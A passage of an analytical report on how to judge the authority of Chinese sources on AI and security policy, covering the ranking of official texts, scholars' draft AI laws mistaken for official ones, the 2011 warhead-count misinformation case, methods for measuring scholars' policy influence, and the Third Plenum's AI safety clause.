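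Military books need a different test because they have no equivalent of the editorial. *Observations on PLA Studies* (Mattis, 2015) summarises guidelines from CNA, an American research organisation, for books by the People's Liberation Army (PLA). An authoritative book probably has principal editors and an editorial committee instead of individually named authors, and its writers will have coordinated the text with the relevant military departments. Mattis compares two well-known books in *So You Want to Be a PLA Expert?* (War on the Rocks, 2015). Thirty-five researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences, which reports to the Central Military Commission, produced *The Science of Military Strategy* and coordinated it across departments. *Unrestricted Warfare* gives two colonels' thoughts on the future of war. Mattis takes a preference for the colonels' book as a sign that an analyst has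 little to offer.

Even a book that passes the test of authority can mislead readers about the present. Mattis adds that Chinese military publications often fail to distinguish what the armed forces can do from what they hope to do, so a committee's chapter on AI-assisted command may describe a plan rather than an existing capability. He also complains that English-language reports cite many retired officers and officers in academic posts, who are easier to find than senior commanders and usually have more to say.

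### Why the *Global Times* is not the *People's Daily*

Reporters often assume that the *Global Times*, a mass-market subsidiary of the *People's Daily*, has some of its parent's authority. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* illustrates this mistake with a headline that *The Guardian* ran after Donald Trump, as president-elect, spoke by telephone with Taiwan's president. The headline said that, according to "state media", China should plan to take Taiwan by force, but the source was a *Global Times* editorial. The researcher Michael Swaine quotes Miller's view that nothing in the *Global Times* is authoritative in any meaningful sense, because it is a commercial newspaper that doesn't represent the *People's Daily*.

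An editorial in the *Global Times* represents the newspaper, and not necessarily the Chinese leadership. Morris (2017), in *Editorial Signals China Won't Back North Korean Aggression*, gives a typical account of people reading one as a signal from the leadership, and he traces the newspaper's ownership through the *People's Daily* to the Party. The editorial may well have matched the leadership's view, but ownership alone couldn't show that. Official statements usually follow within a couple of days, so readers can check an editorial against them.

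Specialists disagree about some bylines. "Zhong Sheng" (钟声), a pen name in the *People's Daily*, sounds like "voice of China" or "voice of the centre". Swaine first called Zhong Sheng articles quasi-authoritative, but in a later paper he called them, at best, a prominent kind of non-authoritative source. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calls the 2025 Zhong Sheng articles on American tariffs "editorials", which would put them at the top of Godwin and Miller's table. Swaine's later view seems more accurate, since the newspaper has a separate format for editorials and did not use it for these articles.

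The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss told The China Project that early commentaries in non-authoritative newspapers can still show what domestic pressure the government is under, as long as readers remember that the government is allowing that pressure. These newspapers also help to show the limits of acceptable debate.

The speaker also matters more than the newspaper. Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026) reports that Wu Zeng, a vice minister of justice, told a press conference that comprehensive legislation on AI was a priority. It also quotes Li Changan, a university economist, who calls the regulation of technology ethics one of the industry's biggest challenges. Wu was describing the government's work programme, while Li was giving a newspaper his opinion. Summarising both as "Chinese media call for AI ethics rules" would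 omit the more important point, that a vice minister called AI legislation a priority.

### A ranking for texts on AI

To judge how official a Chinese text on AI is, it helps to ask who approved it and whom it binds. The table lists texts from the highest political authority to the lowest.

| Kind of text | Who approved it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' words and Central Committee decisions | Officials vet a leader's published words. The Central Committee adopts its decisions. | Party bodies and officials, as political direction |
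| Laws and State Council documents | The National People's Congress (NPC) or its Standing Committee passes laws. The State Council issues regulations and plans. | Laws and regulations bind everyone they cover. Plans bind ministries and provinces. |
| Ministry rules | One or more ministries or regulators | Companies and people in the field concerned |
| Technical committees' standards and frameworks | The committee drafts them. The state's standards authorities approve national standards. | Mandatory standards bind companies. Recommended standards and frameworks bind nobody directly. |
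| State think tanks' white papers | The institute | Nobody |
| Signed journal articles | The journal's editors | Nobody |
| Social-media posts | The staff who run the account, or only the writer | Nobody |

A document's political rank doesn't always match its legal force. The State Council's "AI Plus" blueprint ranks above any ministry rule, but a company can't be fined for breaking it. The Cyberspace Administration's labelling measures rank lower, yet since 1 September 2025 they have required visible and hidden labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. An analyst who wants to know the leadership's priorities should start at the top of the table, and a company's lawyer should start with the ministry rules.

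China has regulated each new kind of AI through such rules instead of statutes, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information apply to AI companies when they handle data. But *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes that these laws don't amount to a single AI statute, and that the State Council's 2024 regulation on network data doesn't classify or approve AI models. The courts partly fill the gap. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued 24 provisions on AI disputes, which Mondaq's *China's Supreme People's Court Issues AI Dispute Adjudication Guidance* (2026) describes as guidance on applying existing laws. The provisions fit best beside the ministry rules, although they are addressed to judges.

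Journalists sometimes describe a rule as having a higher legal status than it has. In September 2024 the Cyberspace Administration published draft measures on labelling AI-generated content for comment. TechNode's *China drafts national law on labeling AI generated content* (2024) called them a national law in its headline and a draft of "a new law" in its first sentence, although that sentence correctly named the regulator. The mistake suggests that China's legislature had taken up the subject. When the legislature does act, there is a recorded vote. On 6 November 2026 the NPC Standing Committee ratified an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). After a ratification, a reader can safely write that China as a state supports the organisation.

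One announcement can also contain both proposals and rules already in force. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry published 40 proposed additions to China's list of export-controlled technologies and gave the public a month to comment. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) counts 23 AI technologies among them. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that the same announcement requires companies to register exports of all 40 technologies with immediate effect, until the final list comes into force. In October it was therefore premature to say that China had restricted exports of AI models, but also wrong to describe the announcement as only a draft.

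Frameworks are easy to mistake for regulation. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework lists agents among the risks to be governed, and three agencies issued guidelines on agents in May 2026, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* still rates the reach of Chinese regulation over agents at zero. A recommended standard, however, can bind companies in practice if the regulator uses it to decide which products may launch.

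Articles that officials write under their own names fall between official positions and individual arguments. Wang Hongyu, a division chief in the research office of the NPC Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission, wrote about AI legislation in the journal *Studies on Intelligent Society*. The headline of MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) attributes the signal to China. Wang's article deserves attention because Wang probably knows more than most professors about what the drafters are discussing, but a division chief can't commit the legislature the way a minister such as Chen Yixin can commit his ministry.

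Reprints are harder to rank. *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law* (Cowhig, 2026) reports that *Qiushi* reprinted an article on AI and the rule of law by Zou Zugeng, a professor, from *Guangming Daily*, the Party's newspaper for intellectuals. Godwin and Miller, who call the newspaper *Enlightenment Daily*, say that its editorials and commentator articles represent it, but Zou's article is neither. The reprint shows that editors at *Qiushi*, a journal with high standing, wanted more people to read him. This is good evidence that his argument is acceptable in public, but weak evidence that the Party has adopted it. It would be worth checking whether the reprint ran in the magazine itself or only on its website, which carries much more material.

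### Ranking four texts from one collection

The four translated texts that Arcesati and Creemers discuss range from the second row of the table to the sixth, although they appear to have equal standing on the CSIS web page. They support different claims on the scale from "this author thinks X" to "X guides policy".

The State Council's text is a readout of an executive meeting under Premier Li Qiang. It shows the government's institutional position that AI should help to upgrade the economy. It is also the only one of the four texts that gives much evidence of what guides policy, because ministries have to act on decisions from such a meeting. A reader would need a later plan or budget to show that they did. The readout's headline concerns rural revitalisation, and Creemers presents it as a report on AI in the countryside, while Arcesati concludes from it that the government sees AI's greatest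 promise in manufacturing. Readouts often cover several agenda items, so a reader needs to check which item a sentence on AI belongs to before quoting it.

Wu Zhaohui was vice minister of science and technology when he predicted that AI, especially artificial general intelligence, would merge with biological, physical and digital systems and bring a new industrial revolution. His remarks show what he thinks and what a senior official may say in public. They come close to showing his ministry's position, but he didn't head the ministry, and he was making a forecast, not giving an instruction. Wu had also worked on combining brains and computers as a scientist at Zhejiang University, so the emphasis on that subject may be his own. Arcesati cites his remarks together with the readout as evidence of how "China's government regards AI". The two texts support that reading for the economic argument,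 which appears in both, but not for the merging of minds and machines, which only Wu mentions.

CAICT's white paper on AI-generated content shows CAICT's position. The industry ministry runs the institute but didn't issue the paper, so writing "the ministry believes" goes too far. The paper also refers to the Cyberspace Administration's 2021 guidelines on algorithms. An analyst using those guidelines should cite them directly, since they rank higher than the paper.

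Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong's journal article supports only the two weakest claims, that they hold the views in it and that a journal was able to print them. Xi has presented the AI revolution as an opportunity for China to overtake the countries ahead of it, but Arcesati notes that Huang and Yao expect this to be difficult. Readers can still learn from the article, but not from the readout, that at least in this journal, two academics could be more pessimistic than the general secretary about China's chances, provided that they blamed American dominance.

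Creemers also drew three conclusions about China's approach from the whole set, and ranking the texts changes how well each conclusion is supported. His view that AI is critical to China's growth model is the best supported, because it rests on the readout and the vice minister. His view that managing risk is a first priority, above all risk to the regime, comes mainly from the white paper and the journal article. It is probably true, but the binding rules on political content are much better evidence for it. The third conclusion, that China's economy will compete more directly with Western ones, is mostly his own inference from the industrial strategy.

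### Scholars' drafts mistaken for China's AI law

In 2023 the State Council put a draft AI law on its legislative plan. That August, a team led by Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) released "Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law". The text was a proposal from scholars, but it looked like a bill, with chapters, numbered articles and penalties. It proposed a national AI office and a "negative list" of activities that would need a government permit, and its Articles 25 and 50 called for human control of AI.

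DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0* (2023) labels the English translation an unofficial scholars' draft, and the Chinese title included the words "expert suggestion draft". Trivium China's *An artificial artificial intelligence law* (2023) reported within days that policymakers hadn't written it. A second version followed in April 2024. The University of Cologne's *Q&A with the creators of China's expert draft AI law* says that 20 scholars and experts produced the draft in a government-funded CASS project. The Chinese government funds a great deal of research, and that funding doesn't make the results government proposals.

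Another group published a rival text in March 2024. According to CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024), the text came from the WeChat account of an institute at East China University of Political Science and Law, and its full title adds "Draft for Suggestions from Scholars". Huanqiu, the website of the *Global Times*, names Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law as a leading author. In the ranking above, the text counts as a signed academic proposal on a social-media account.

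Several English-language sources gave these texts a higher status than they had:

- The headline of Beijing Normal University's *China Released the First "Demonstration Artificial Intelligence Law 1.0 (Expert Draft)"* makes China the issuer. Its first sentence correctly names the CASS team.
- CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, the web page that introduces the March 2024 translation, describes the text as "a preliminary draft of China's proposed AI Law". The translation itself gives the scholars' names and the WeChat source.
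- *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025), a comparison of regulation in different countries, files the CASS and March 2024 texts under "China's soft-law instruments", next to industry standards. Soft law is non-binding guidance that an authority has issued, and no authority issued these.
- *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) puts CASS beside the State Council as a body that has announced its intention to work towards a national AI law. It also lists the law among China's AI laws and regulations as "expected in 2024/2025".

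CSET's labels are surprising because its translation is careful and AGORA, a related database, lists the text as not enacted and includes "Scholars' Draft" in the title of its entry, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024). A reader who checked only the CSET page would misunderstand the text's status.

Scholars' proposals are understandably confused with official positions, since scholars do influence Chinese legislation. *From Brussels Effect to Gravity Assists* (2023), a history of China's privacy law, finds that scholars' bills often have considerable influence on the formal process. A State Council office commissioned one such bill on privacy from Zhou Hanhua's team in 2005. But DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* reports that little of that draft is visible in the law that took effect in 2021, because the effort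 stalled for years and the technology changed. Unlike a draft that scholars write on their own initiative, a commissioned draft shows that an agency is thinking about a law, but not that it will accept the scholars' articles. The DigiChina page describes the CASS text as a reference for legislative work and calls its link to any eventual law uncertain, though one of the invited commentators wrote that the text suggests what the official law will cover.

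Bills from delegates to the National People's Congress (NPC) can also sound official. *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*, by Changhao Wei, counts 268 bills that delegates submitted in 2025. One group of delegates, including the Party secretary of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, proposed an AI law with risk categories. Geopolitechs (2025) reports that *Legal Daily* put the proposal on its front page and the NPC's website reposted it. The website was passing on a newspaper report about some of the NPC's members, though its address might lead a foreign reader to think the NPC backed the plan. Wei found no meaningful news of the AI law in the committees' reports on the delegates' bills.

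The official AI law was still unfinished in late 2026. National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) translates the State Council's promise to speed up comprehensive AI legislation, but an AI law isn't among the 14 draft laws that the plan sends to the legislature. The NPC Standing Committee's annual report promised only further research, according to Cao and Jiang's *Emerging sectors in legislative focus* (2026). On 4 November, Caixin reported that China would accelerate the work but still had no unified national AI law. The Caixin page is also tagged "Zhejiang University version of the AI law", so another academic draft may soon confuse readers.

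Readers can check in a few minutes whether a Chinese "draft law" is official. A government or legislative body issues an official draft and posts it on its website, usually with a deadline and an address for comments. A scholars' draft comes from a research group and is often labeled 专家建议稿 (expert suggestion draft) or 学者建议稿 (scholars' suggestion draft).

### The warheads that came from a magazine

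A dispute in 2011 and 2012 over the size of China's nuclear arsenal shows what happens when nobody ranks the sources for a number. In September 2011 Phillip Karber, a Georgetown University professor who had worked at the Pentagon, presented his students' research on Chinese military tunnels. According to *Nuclear Quacks and Clucks* (Kulacki, 2011), one slide cited "Chinese statements" that China had 3,500 nuclear warheads. The *Washington Post* put the research on its front page that November. The US government and independent researchers estimated the arsenal at about a tenth of the study's upper figure of 3,000.

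Gregory Kulacki, a China specialist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, looked up the sources on the slides. In *The Sources of Karber's Sources* (2011), he explains that the "Chinese statements" were blog posts questioning numbers the bloggers had seen online. He traced the numbers to a September 1995 article in *The Trend*, a Hong Kong magazine hostile to the Communist Party. The article, written under the pen name "Counter Left", claimed to draw on a leaked document from the Chinese defence ministry.

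He then found a similar article by Bradley Hahn, an American naval officer, in the October 1986 issue of a British journal, *Navy International*. Hahn divided China's warheads into 44% bombs, 34% strategic missiles, 20% tactical missiles and 2% mines, compared with 40%, 34%, 25% and 1% in *The Trend*. Two weeks before *The Trend*, *Zhengming*, which came from the same office, had reported 1,245 warheads by 1985, close to Hahn's total of about 1,230. Its count also stopped at 1985, although it was published ten years later. So the secret Chinese figures may have come from Hahn.

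Kulacki calls borrowing from Hahn one possible explanation and writes that some of the data "appears to have been lifted". Fravel, a political scientist at MIT, retold the story in The Diplomat and stated as fact that Hahn's article was the original source. Kulacki's evidence is strong, but Fravel dropped his hedges, which is the kind of change Kulacki was complaining about.

Karber's team then released a new slide that attributed a figure of 2,350 warheads to "PRC '95 data". Kulacki (2011), in *More on the Chinese Warhead Issue*, found that the source was a blog post whose first sentence credits *The Trend*. Fravel traced another claim in the study, that China had 12 missile brigades facing India, eight of them in Tibet, to a Hong Kong television programme. The programme cited an essay in an Indian newspaper, but Fravel couldn't find the essay. He calls this "information laundering", since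 each step hides where the information came from.

The study did use some authoritative material. According to Space Daily's *US experts skeptical over report on China nuclear force*, the study's sources ranged from a fictionalised television drama to a 400-page manual by the Second Artillery, which ran China's missiles. The manual could support claims about tunnels or missile operations, but it did not support the warhead count on the slides. Analysts have to rank the source of each claim separately, because one authoritative document doesn't make the others in the same bibliography more reliable.

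Weak sources don't prove that a number is false, and Kulacki's tracing alone couldn't show how many warheads China had. Other evidence came from US officials. One said that the government's assessment hadn't changed, and in August 2012 the general in charge of US nuclear forces put the Chinese arsenal "in the range of several hundred", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *STRATCOM Commander Rejects High Estimates for Chinese Nuclear Arsenal*. China has since built hundreds of missile silos, as Kulacki (2024) accepts on the basis of satellite images in *Some Things You Need to Know About that New York Times Article*. The silos don't support the 2011 estimate, which was about warheads that supposedly existed already.

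The correction also spread less widely than the claim. In *No, China Does Not Have 3,000 Nuclear Weapons* (2011), the Federation of American Scientists collected headlines such as "China may have 3000 n-warheads" and worried that people would remember them. A Chinese blog's figure for the army's AI budget could reach an English report the same way. Because the blog is in Chinese, the figure would look like inside information to anyone who couldn't read it.

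### Where rank is a poor guide

Even a high-ranking official document can be ambiguous. The State Council's 2025 legislative plan dropped the AI law listed in the 2023 and 2024 plans and called instead for advancing legislation "for the sound development of AI". *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025) reports that many people took this to mean that China had paused the law. Zhang Linghan argued in *Legal Daily* that the change reflected a broader strategy, not a loss of urgency. She had helped write one of the scholars' drafts of the law, so she had a reason to favor that reading. The phrase fits both readings, and its drafters may have chosen it because ministries hadn't agreed on a single law. A reader can report the new wording and both interpretations, but can't cite the plan as proof of either.

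Deng Xiaoping's guidance from the early 1990s is an older example. Its best-known part is that China should hide its capabilities and bide its time, but the next four characters add that China should still "do something". The Asan Forum essay concludes that this contradiction left future leaders as much flexibility as possible. It also warns that authoritative texts can stop applying without notice, since nobody reading Party documents in 1975 could have predicted the goals of 1985.

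Lower-ranking authors can help outsiders interpret such phrases. In 2002 the Party announced a "period of strategic opportunity", meaning 20 years in which a generally stable world would let China pursue reforms at home. As 2022 approached, outsiders wanted to know whether the Party still held this view. In 2019 the well-connected scholar Da Wei argued that the period was continuing, because Washington had not yet designed policies to contain China. His article couldn't settle the question for the Party, but outsiders could learn from it which conditions Chinese specialists considered relevant. Zhang's article on the AI law is useful in the same way.

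Official social-media accounts look more authoritative than they are. The main military and state bodies post on Weibo, China's equivalent of X, and Ji considers it a timely source for announcements. But he thinks that young officers or civilian staff probably run the accounts and sometimes go beyond their instructions. The account of the Eastern Theater Command, which covers Taiwan, has replied to ordinary users and eagerly hinted at a fight. Many Chinese readers took its posts as a sign of imminent military action, but none came. A post that matches a statement by the defence ministry or Xinhua can be ranked with that statement, though the analyst may as well cite the statement itself. A post that goes further should stay at the bottom of the table, even if the account has a blue verification badge.

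Deleted posts are also poor evidence of secrets. Weiss suggests that when Chinese media remove a story, its editors went too far. That is often right, but a post can also be deleted because of a simple mistake. In 2019 the army's official account posted a patriotic article that quoted a poem by Wang Jingwei, whom the Chinese government regards as a traitor for collaborating with Japan. Ji thinks the editor probably knew the poem but not who wrote it. Readers pointed out the mistake in the comments, and the post came down.

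## Judging whether a scholar influences policy

A signed article commits only its author, but officials do take ideas from some authors. The ranking of documents doesn't identify them, because it gives an article by a provincial lecturer the same rank as one by the head of a state institute, whose readers are much more likely to include officials. An analyst therefore has to assess the author as well as the text.

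Wuthnow, Ji and Gilroy (2021) wrote *A Methodology for Evaluating Chinese Academic Publications* at the US National Defense University to help analysts collect and prioritise work by Chinese scholars who have "observable policy influence". They expected publications to matter more as foreign access to scholars in China declined. They wanted collection to be transparent and consistent, and analysts to be more confident that they were reading influential scholars. The university's public summary gives these aims but doesn't list the selection criteria.

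In her doctoral thesis, *The construction of China's national interest*, Sabine Mokry (2023) argues that an expert's influence on foreign policy depends on how close the expert is to the party-state and how open the state is to advice. She has since turned the thesis into a book.

### Public records of closeness

Personal ties matter in Chinese politics, but outsiders can rarely observe them, so Mokry relied on public institutional records. The table lists the records she used for scholars, with a reason for caution about each.

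| Record | Where to look | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Past work for the state, Party or military | CV or university profile | The post may have been junior or long ago |
| Seat on an official advisory group | Profiles and ministry websites | The foreign ministry's own list was out of date |
| Government grants and commissioned research | The National Social Science Fund's website, CVs | Grants have become common |
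| Government awards | CV | An award may be for old work |
| Briefing to the Politburo | Published topics and speakers of study sessions | The advice itself usually stays secret |
| Regular contact with officials | Profiles, and news pages of think tanks | Attending a seminar doesn't mean that anyone listened |

For think tanks, Mokry checked whether the institute belonged to a central ministry, the Party's Central Committee or the Central Military Commission. She also checked whether the state had named it a "high-end pilot think tank" (国家高端智库). The state chose 25 in November 2015 and five more in March 2020. According to research she cites, these think tanks send uncensored reports directly to the top leadership.

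In spring 2021 she listed 168 professors of international relations from 21 departments, scored them on these records, and picked ten close and ten distant scholars to study. The distant group includes Yan Xuetong of Tsinghua University and Wang Jisi of Peking University, two of the Chinese scholars whom foreigners quote most, so foreign readers who judge closeness by fame will often get it wrong. Wang's proposal that China should "move west" often gets credit for inspiring the Belt and Road Initiative, China's infrastructure programme abroad. The distant group also includes Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who works on information security and cyberspace governance.

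The scores also go out of date. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University was in the distant group too, but he now oversees his university's national security programme, which might change his score.

Scholars with strong records don't always leave a text that outsiders can read. Zheng Nanning, who lectured to the Politburo on AI, has the most impressive entry in the table, but his suggestions went unreported, so outsiders don't know what he told the leaders.

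### Signs that officials want advice

Mokry distinguishes the state's demand for a type of expert from its demand for advice on a subject. Demand for think tanks rose in January 2015, when the General Offices of the Central Committee and the State Council issued a joint guideline. The guideline told agencies to publish what they needed to know, to hold hearings and seminars with think tanks, and to take the think tanks' findings seriously.

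University scholars got the opposite message. In December 2016 Xi called educators "engineers of the human soul" and told universities to adhere to Marxism. Mokry describes the restrictions that followed, including limits on foreign travel, meetings with foreigners and research with overseas partners. From 2017, universities also dismissed or disciplined many more academics.

Funding reflects which subjects officials want studied. Each year the National Social Science Fund, whose office answers to the Propaganda Department, publishes a list of topics for its most prestigious grants. Mokry found that in the lists from 2013 to 2021, the share of topics in international studies fell steadily after 2016, while mentions of Party ideology rose steeply. She couldn't do the same analysis for think tanks because only about a third disclose their finances.

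The wording of funding calls matters more than the number of AI topics in them. A call for research on how to test AI models for dangerous capabilities suggests that officials lack an answer, while a call for research on the significance of Xi's remarks on AI suggests that they already have a position and want scholars to explain it. A simple count of AI topics would include both.

There are good signs that Chinese officials want advice on AI. The State Council put an AI law on its legislative plan in 2023, which gave legal scholars a reason to write drafts. TC260's invitation to help write a standard for grading risks is better evidence, because it set a definite task and officials will have to do something with the answers.

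### Tracing an idea into official language

Closeness and demand show that a scholar could have influenced policy. To judge whether one did, Mokry looked at who published an idea first, starting with the official texts. In Pekingology's podcast interview *How Experts Shape Chinese Foreign Policy* (2026), she says she read about 150 official statements, from Party congress reports to speeches by the foreign minister, and found around 200 small changes in wording, such as from "participating in" global governance to "leading" it.

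To find such changes, she split official sentences into the actor, the verb, any words that qualify the verb, and the object. A new verb usually means a change of degree, and a new object means a change of subject. She then looked for each change in experts' publications and noted when it first appeared. If the expert's text and the official one came out in the same year, she compared the exact dates.

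An expert's text may predate an official statement without having influenced it, so Mokry also read the relevant passage in the expert's text. In March 2019, for example, Premier Li Keqiang described the world as facing growing uncertainty, which was new in the official statements. An earlier article had named growing uncertainty as the main feature of international politics, and Mokry counted it as a possible source. She rejected another article, on Australia's diplomatic choices within its alliance with the United States, because it mentioned uncertainty only in a footnote about an Australian government white paper.

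If the official text came first, the scholar was probably elaborating a line officials had already decided. This is very common. Mokry says in the Pekingology interview that officials tend to issue vague slogans and think tanks then suggest what the slogans could mean in practice. A foreigner who reads only the think tank's paper can easily mistake it for the origin of the policy.

The test works less well in the other direction, because an article that came out before a policy didn't necessarily influence it. An official may have asked the scholar to try out the idea in public before the government committed itself. Mokry says she doesn't cover this possibility and can never be completely certain which way the influence ran. The scholar and the official may also have had the same idea independently, or the scholar may have heard at a meeting what was coming.

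If an official text came out before a scholar's article, the dates can show that the article was not the source of the policy, but not that the scholar had no part in it. Universities and companies contributed to Framework 2.0, for example, and some of their staff may have published articles explaining it afterwards. Going by the dates, they would look like followers even if they had helped to write it.

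Distinctive wording makes influence easier to judge. A polar research institute coined the description of China as a "near-Arctic state" in 2010, and the government adopted it in 2018, according to Pekingology. Few people would invent that phrase independently, so the eight-year gap does little to weaken the evidence of influence. By contrast, one of the changes that Mokry links to a scholar is the ambition to treat "both symptoms and root causes" of problems, a common Chinese idiom that an official could have picked up anywhere.

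### When close and distant experts mattered

Mokry found 36 instances in which scholars influenced official language, and 85 for think-tank analysts. The table shows how each group's instances divide.

| Position of the expert | Scholars (36) | Think tanks (85) |
|---|---|---|
| Close, when the state wanted advice | 67% | 22% |
| Distant, when the state wanted advice | 25% | 35% |
| Close, when it did not | 8% | 23% |
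| Distant, when it did not | 0% | 19% |

Her text on scholars swaps the 25% and the 8%. This report uses the figures from her table, which fit her finding that 92% of the scholars' instances came before the tightening of 2016.

The think-tank figures in *Do China's Foreign Policy Experts Matter?* surprised Mokry (2025), because she had expected institutes close to the central government to do best when demand for advice was high. Her examples of distant institutes that mattered are the Shanghai Institute for International Studies and the Guangdong Institute for International Strategies, which answer to local governments and meet central officials mostly at lower-level seminars. After the 2015 guideline, their analysts wrote about the faults of the global economic system and how China might reform it, and presented the Belt and Road Initiative as open to regional and international organisations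 as well as states. Reform of global economic governance became steadily more prominent in official speeches from 2016.

Many people in China were criticising the same system at the time, so this one example isn't conclusive. The overall pattern is stronger evidence. Three of the four close institutes published about 84% of the think-tank texts that Mokry collected, which gave them far more chances to match official language by luck, yet the distant institutes account for 54% of the instances.

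Her article names Wang Yiwei of Renmin University as a scholar close to officials who mattered when officials had little demand for scholars' ideas. In 2016 he argued that China should build influence as America does, by offering solutions to international problems that many countries can use. From 2021 Beijing announced its Global Development, Security and Civilization Initiatives, which do roughly that.

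This example is weaker than it looks. Xi's speech on universities, the turning point in Mokry's account, came in December 2016, so Wang had probably written his article before demand fell. Wang was also by far the most prolific of her 20 scholars, with 105 of their 608 articles, and an author who publishes that much will anticipate a good deal of official language. The share for close scholars at times of low demand is 8% of 36, or about three instances. One of Mokry's examples for this group is an article by Liu Changming of Shandong University, whom she elsewhere classes as distant.

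Mokry has a better example from a think tank. In 2013, researchers at the Institute of World Economics and Politics, part of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), compared security with other fields of global governance, pointed out how weak China's position was, and urged the government to do more. In the interview, Mokry says the state had no demand for such advice at the time. Officials became interested later, when they were looking for fields in which China could take a larger role, and she says the debate would have gone nowhere without this interest. The institute's closeness to the government may have kept the idea in circulation until officials wanted it.

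Her figures for scholars need two corrections. The ten close scholars wrote about 60% of the articles, so some of their lead comes from volume, but they still have about seven instances per 100 articles, compared with about four for the distant scholars. Part of the fall after 2016 also arises because an article from 2018 had much less time than one from 2012 to reach an official speech before the thesis's data ended. The think tanks' share rose to 58% after 2015 even though the same problem should have reduced it, so their increase is more convincing than the scholars' decline.

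### Why prominent scholars often repeat the official line

Closeness to the state can also make a scholar more likely to follow its lead. *How Does an Authoritarian State Co-opt Its Social Scientists Studying Civil Society?* (Ma, 2022) examines 14,088 researchers who wrote 12,640 articles in leading Chinese journals between 1998 and 2018. Civil society, meaning charities and other organisations outside the state, is a sensitive subject for the Party.

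Ma mapped who had written articles with whom. Scholars at the centre of this network were connected to all the others through short chains of co-authors. Brokers linked groups that otherwise had little contact. Ma then used software to measure how similar each author's articles were in meaning to the government's Five-Year Plan, and checked a sample of the scores against the judgments of two human readers.

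Scholars at the centre kept closely to the language of the plan. Brokers tended to depart from it, though this effect was much smaller. Funding made no clear difference once Ma compared each scholar's own work over time. Ma speculates that the state works through universities and promotions, so scholars who win grants have often already adapted. If so, a grant number in a footnote is a sign of the author's standing but weak evidence that the money changed the argument.

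If a well-connected professor repeats the official phrase that AI must be "controllable", readers learn very little about what specialists think. Five such professors who regularly write together don't provide five independent opinions. Readers learn more when one of them leaves out a standard phrase or disagrees with it. New ideas are more likely to come from people who work across fields, such as a lawyer who publishes with engineers. Wuthnow and Chen (2020), in *China's 'New-Type' Private Think Tanks*, similarly expect institutes outside the state system to do better when they connect scholarly communities and offer new advice.

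The pattern may be weaker for AI, where much of the writing is technical and the Party has less reason to police it. Ma's measure would also score an article as similar to the plan if it attacked the plan in the plan's own vocabulary. Ma thinks Chinese journals are unlikely to publish such an article, and for civil society that is probably true.

Ma also compared scholars' articles with official plans by date. Articles from 2001 to 2005 resembled the plan then in force more than the next one, while articles from 2006 to 2010 were closer to the plan that followed. Ma infers that the drafters of that later plan had adopted the scholars' account to some degree. But Ma also reports that central officials had used terms such as "social management" since 1998 and discussed them extensively in 2004, so the scholars may have been following officials' speeches that a later plan absorbed. This kind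 of comparison requires finding the earliest official text of any kind, because the most famous document is often a late one.

### Two authors on AI and security

Fu Xiaoqiang and Zhou Hui both touch on national security in their writing about AI, and both would count as close to the state.

Fu is president of CICIR. Mokry classes CICIR as a close institute and lists it under the Party's Central Committee, but in the interview she links it to the Ministry of State Security. Either connection would put Fu near the top of a list of well-placed authors, and a research grant would add little to this. An earlier head of CICIR, Yuan Peng, advised the Party on foreign policy, but an analyst would need separate evidence that Fu does too.

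Fu proposed an information-sharing network in *Study Times* in November 2026, after officials had already asked for something similar. Xi called for technology monitoring and early warning in April 2025, and Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for a system to prevent and control AI risks in September 2026. Judging by the dates, Fu was elaborating on these two texts. He added the shared network itself, which would use AI to find risks and would also watch for risks from AI. If a later plan or budget includes such a network, his article will be a plausible source, though his institute may have recommended the network privately long before.

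Zhou is a legal scholar at CASS, a strong institution. Mokry classes two other CASS institutes as close to policymakers because they answer to the State Council and the Propaganda Department. Zhou's team wrote its 2023 model AI law in a government-funded project, at a time when the State Council was planning a law and officials wanted advice on the subject. None of this shows that he held an advisory post, so the next step would be to look for one in his CV.

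Zhou's team was repeating official language when its draft called for human control of AI. In September 2021, an expert committee under the science ministry had already published ethical norms stating that AI should always remain under human control. The dating test would also favour Zhou if it compared his draft only with Framework 2.0, which called for human control two years later, and with Xi's statement to Trump, which came three years later.

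His more unusual proposals, such as a national AI office and a State Council power to suspend extremely dangerous AI development, are a better test. The official law is still unfinished, so nobody can yet say whether these ideas influenced it. If the official draft gives the State Council the power to suspend development, an analyst should first check whether any ministry suggested it before Zhou did.

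## Reading passages that warn of catastrophe

In August 2024 The Economist asked whether Xi Jinping was an "AI doomer", slang for someone who expects AI to destroy humanity. The article treated one clause in the Third Plenum's July decision as his clearest signal yet. Such a Central Committee decision is as authoritative as Chinese texts get, but the clause is only ten words long in the official English and doesn't mention catastrophe.

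### What the Third Plenum's clause supports

In the official translation, the Party calls on China to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan's more literal translation is "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system." It doesn't include "to ensure", so some of the earnestness in the official English comes from the translators.

There is a reasonable case for The Economist's reading. The clause appears alongside items on food, drugs and biological risks, which is why Sheehan took it to be about large public hazards. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 had already said that AI must always remain under human control, and at a summit in Britain a few weeks later, China signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI.

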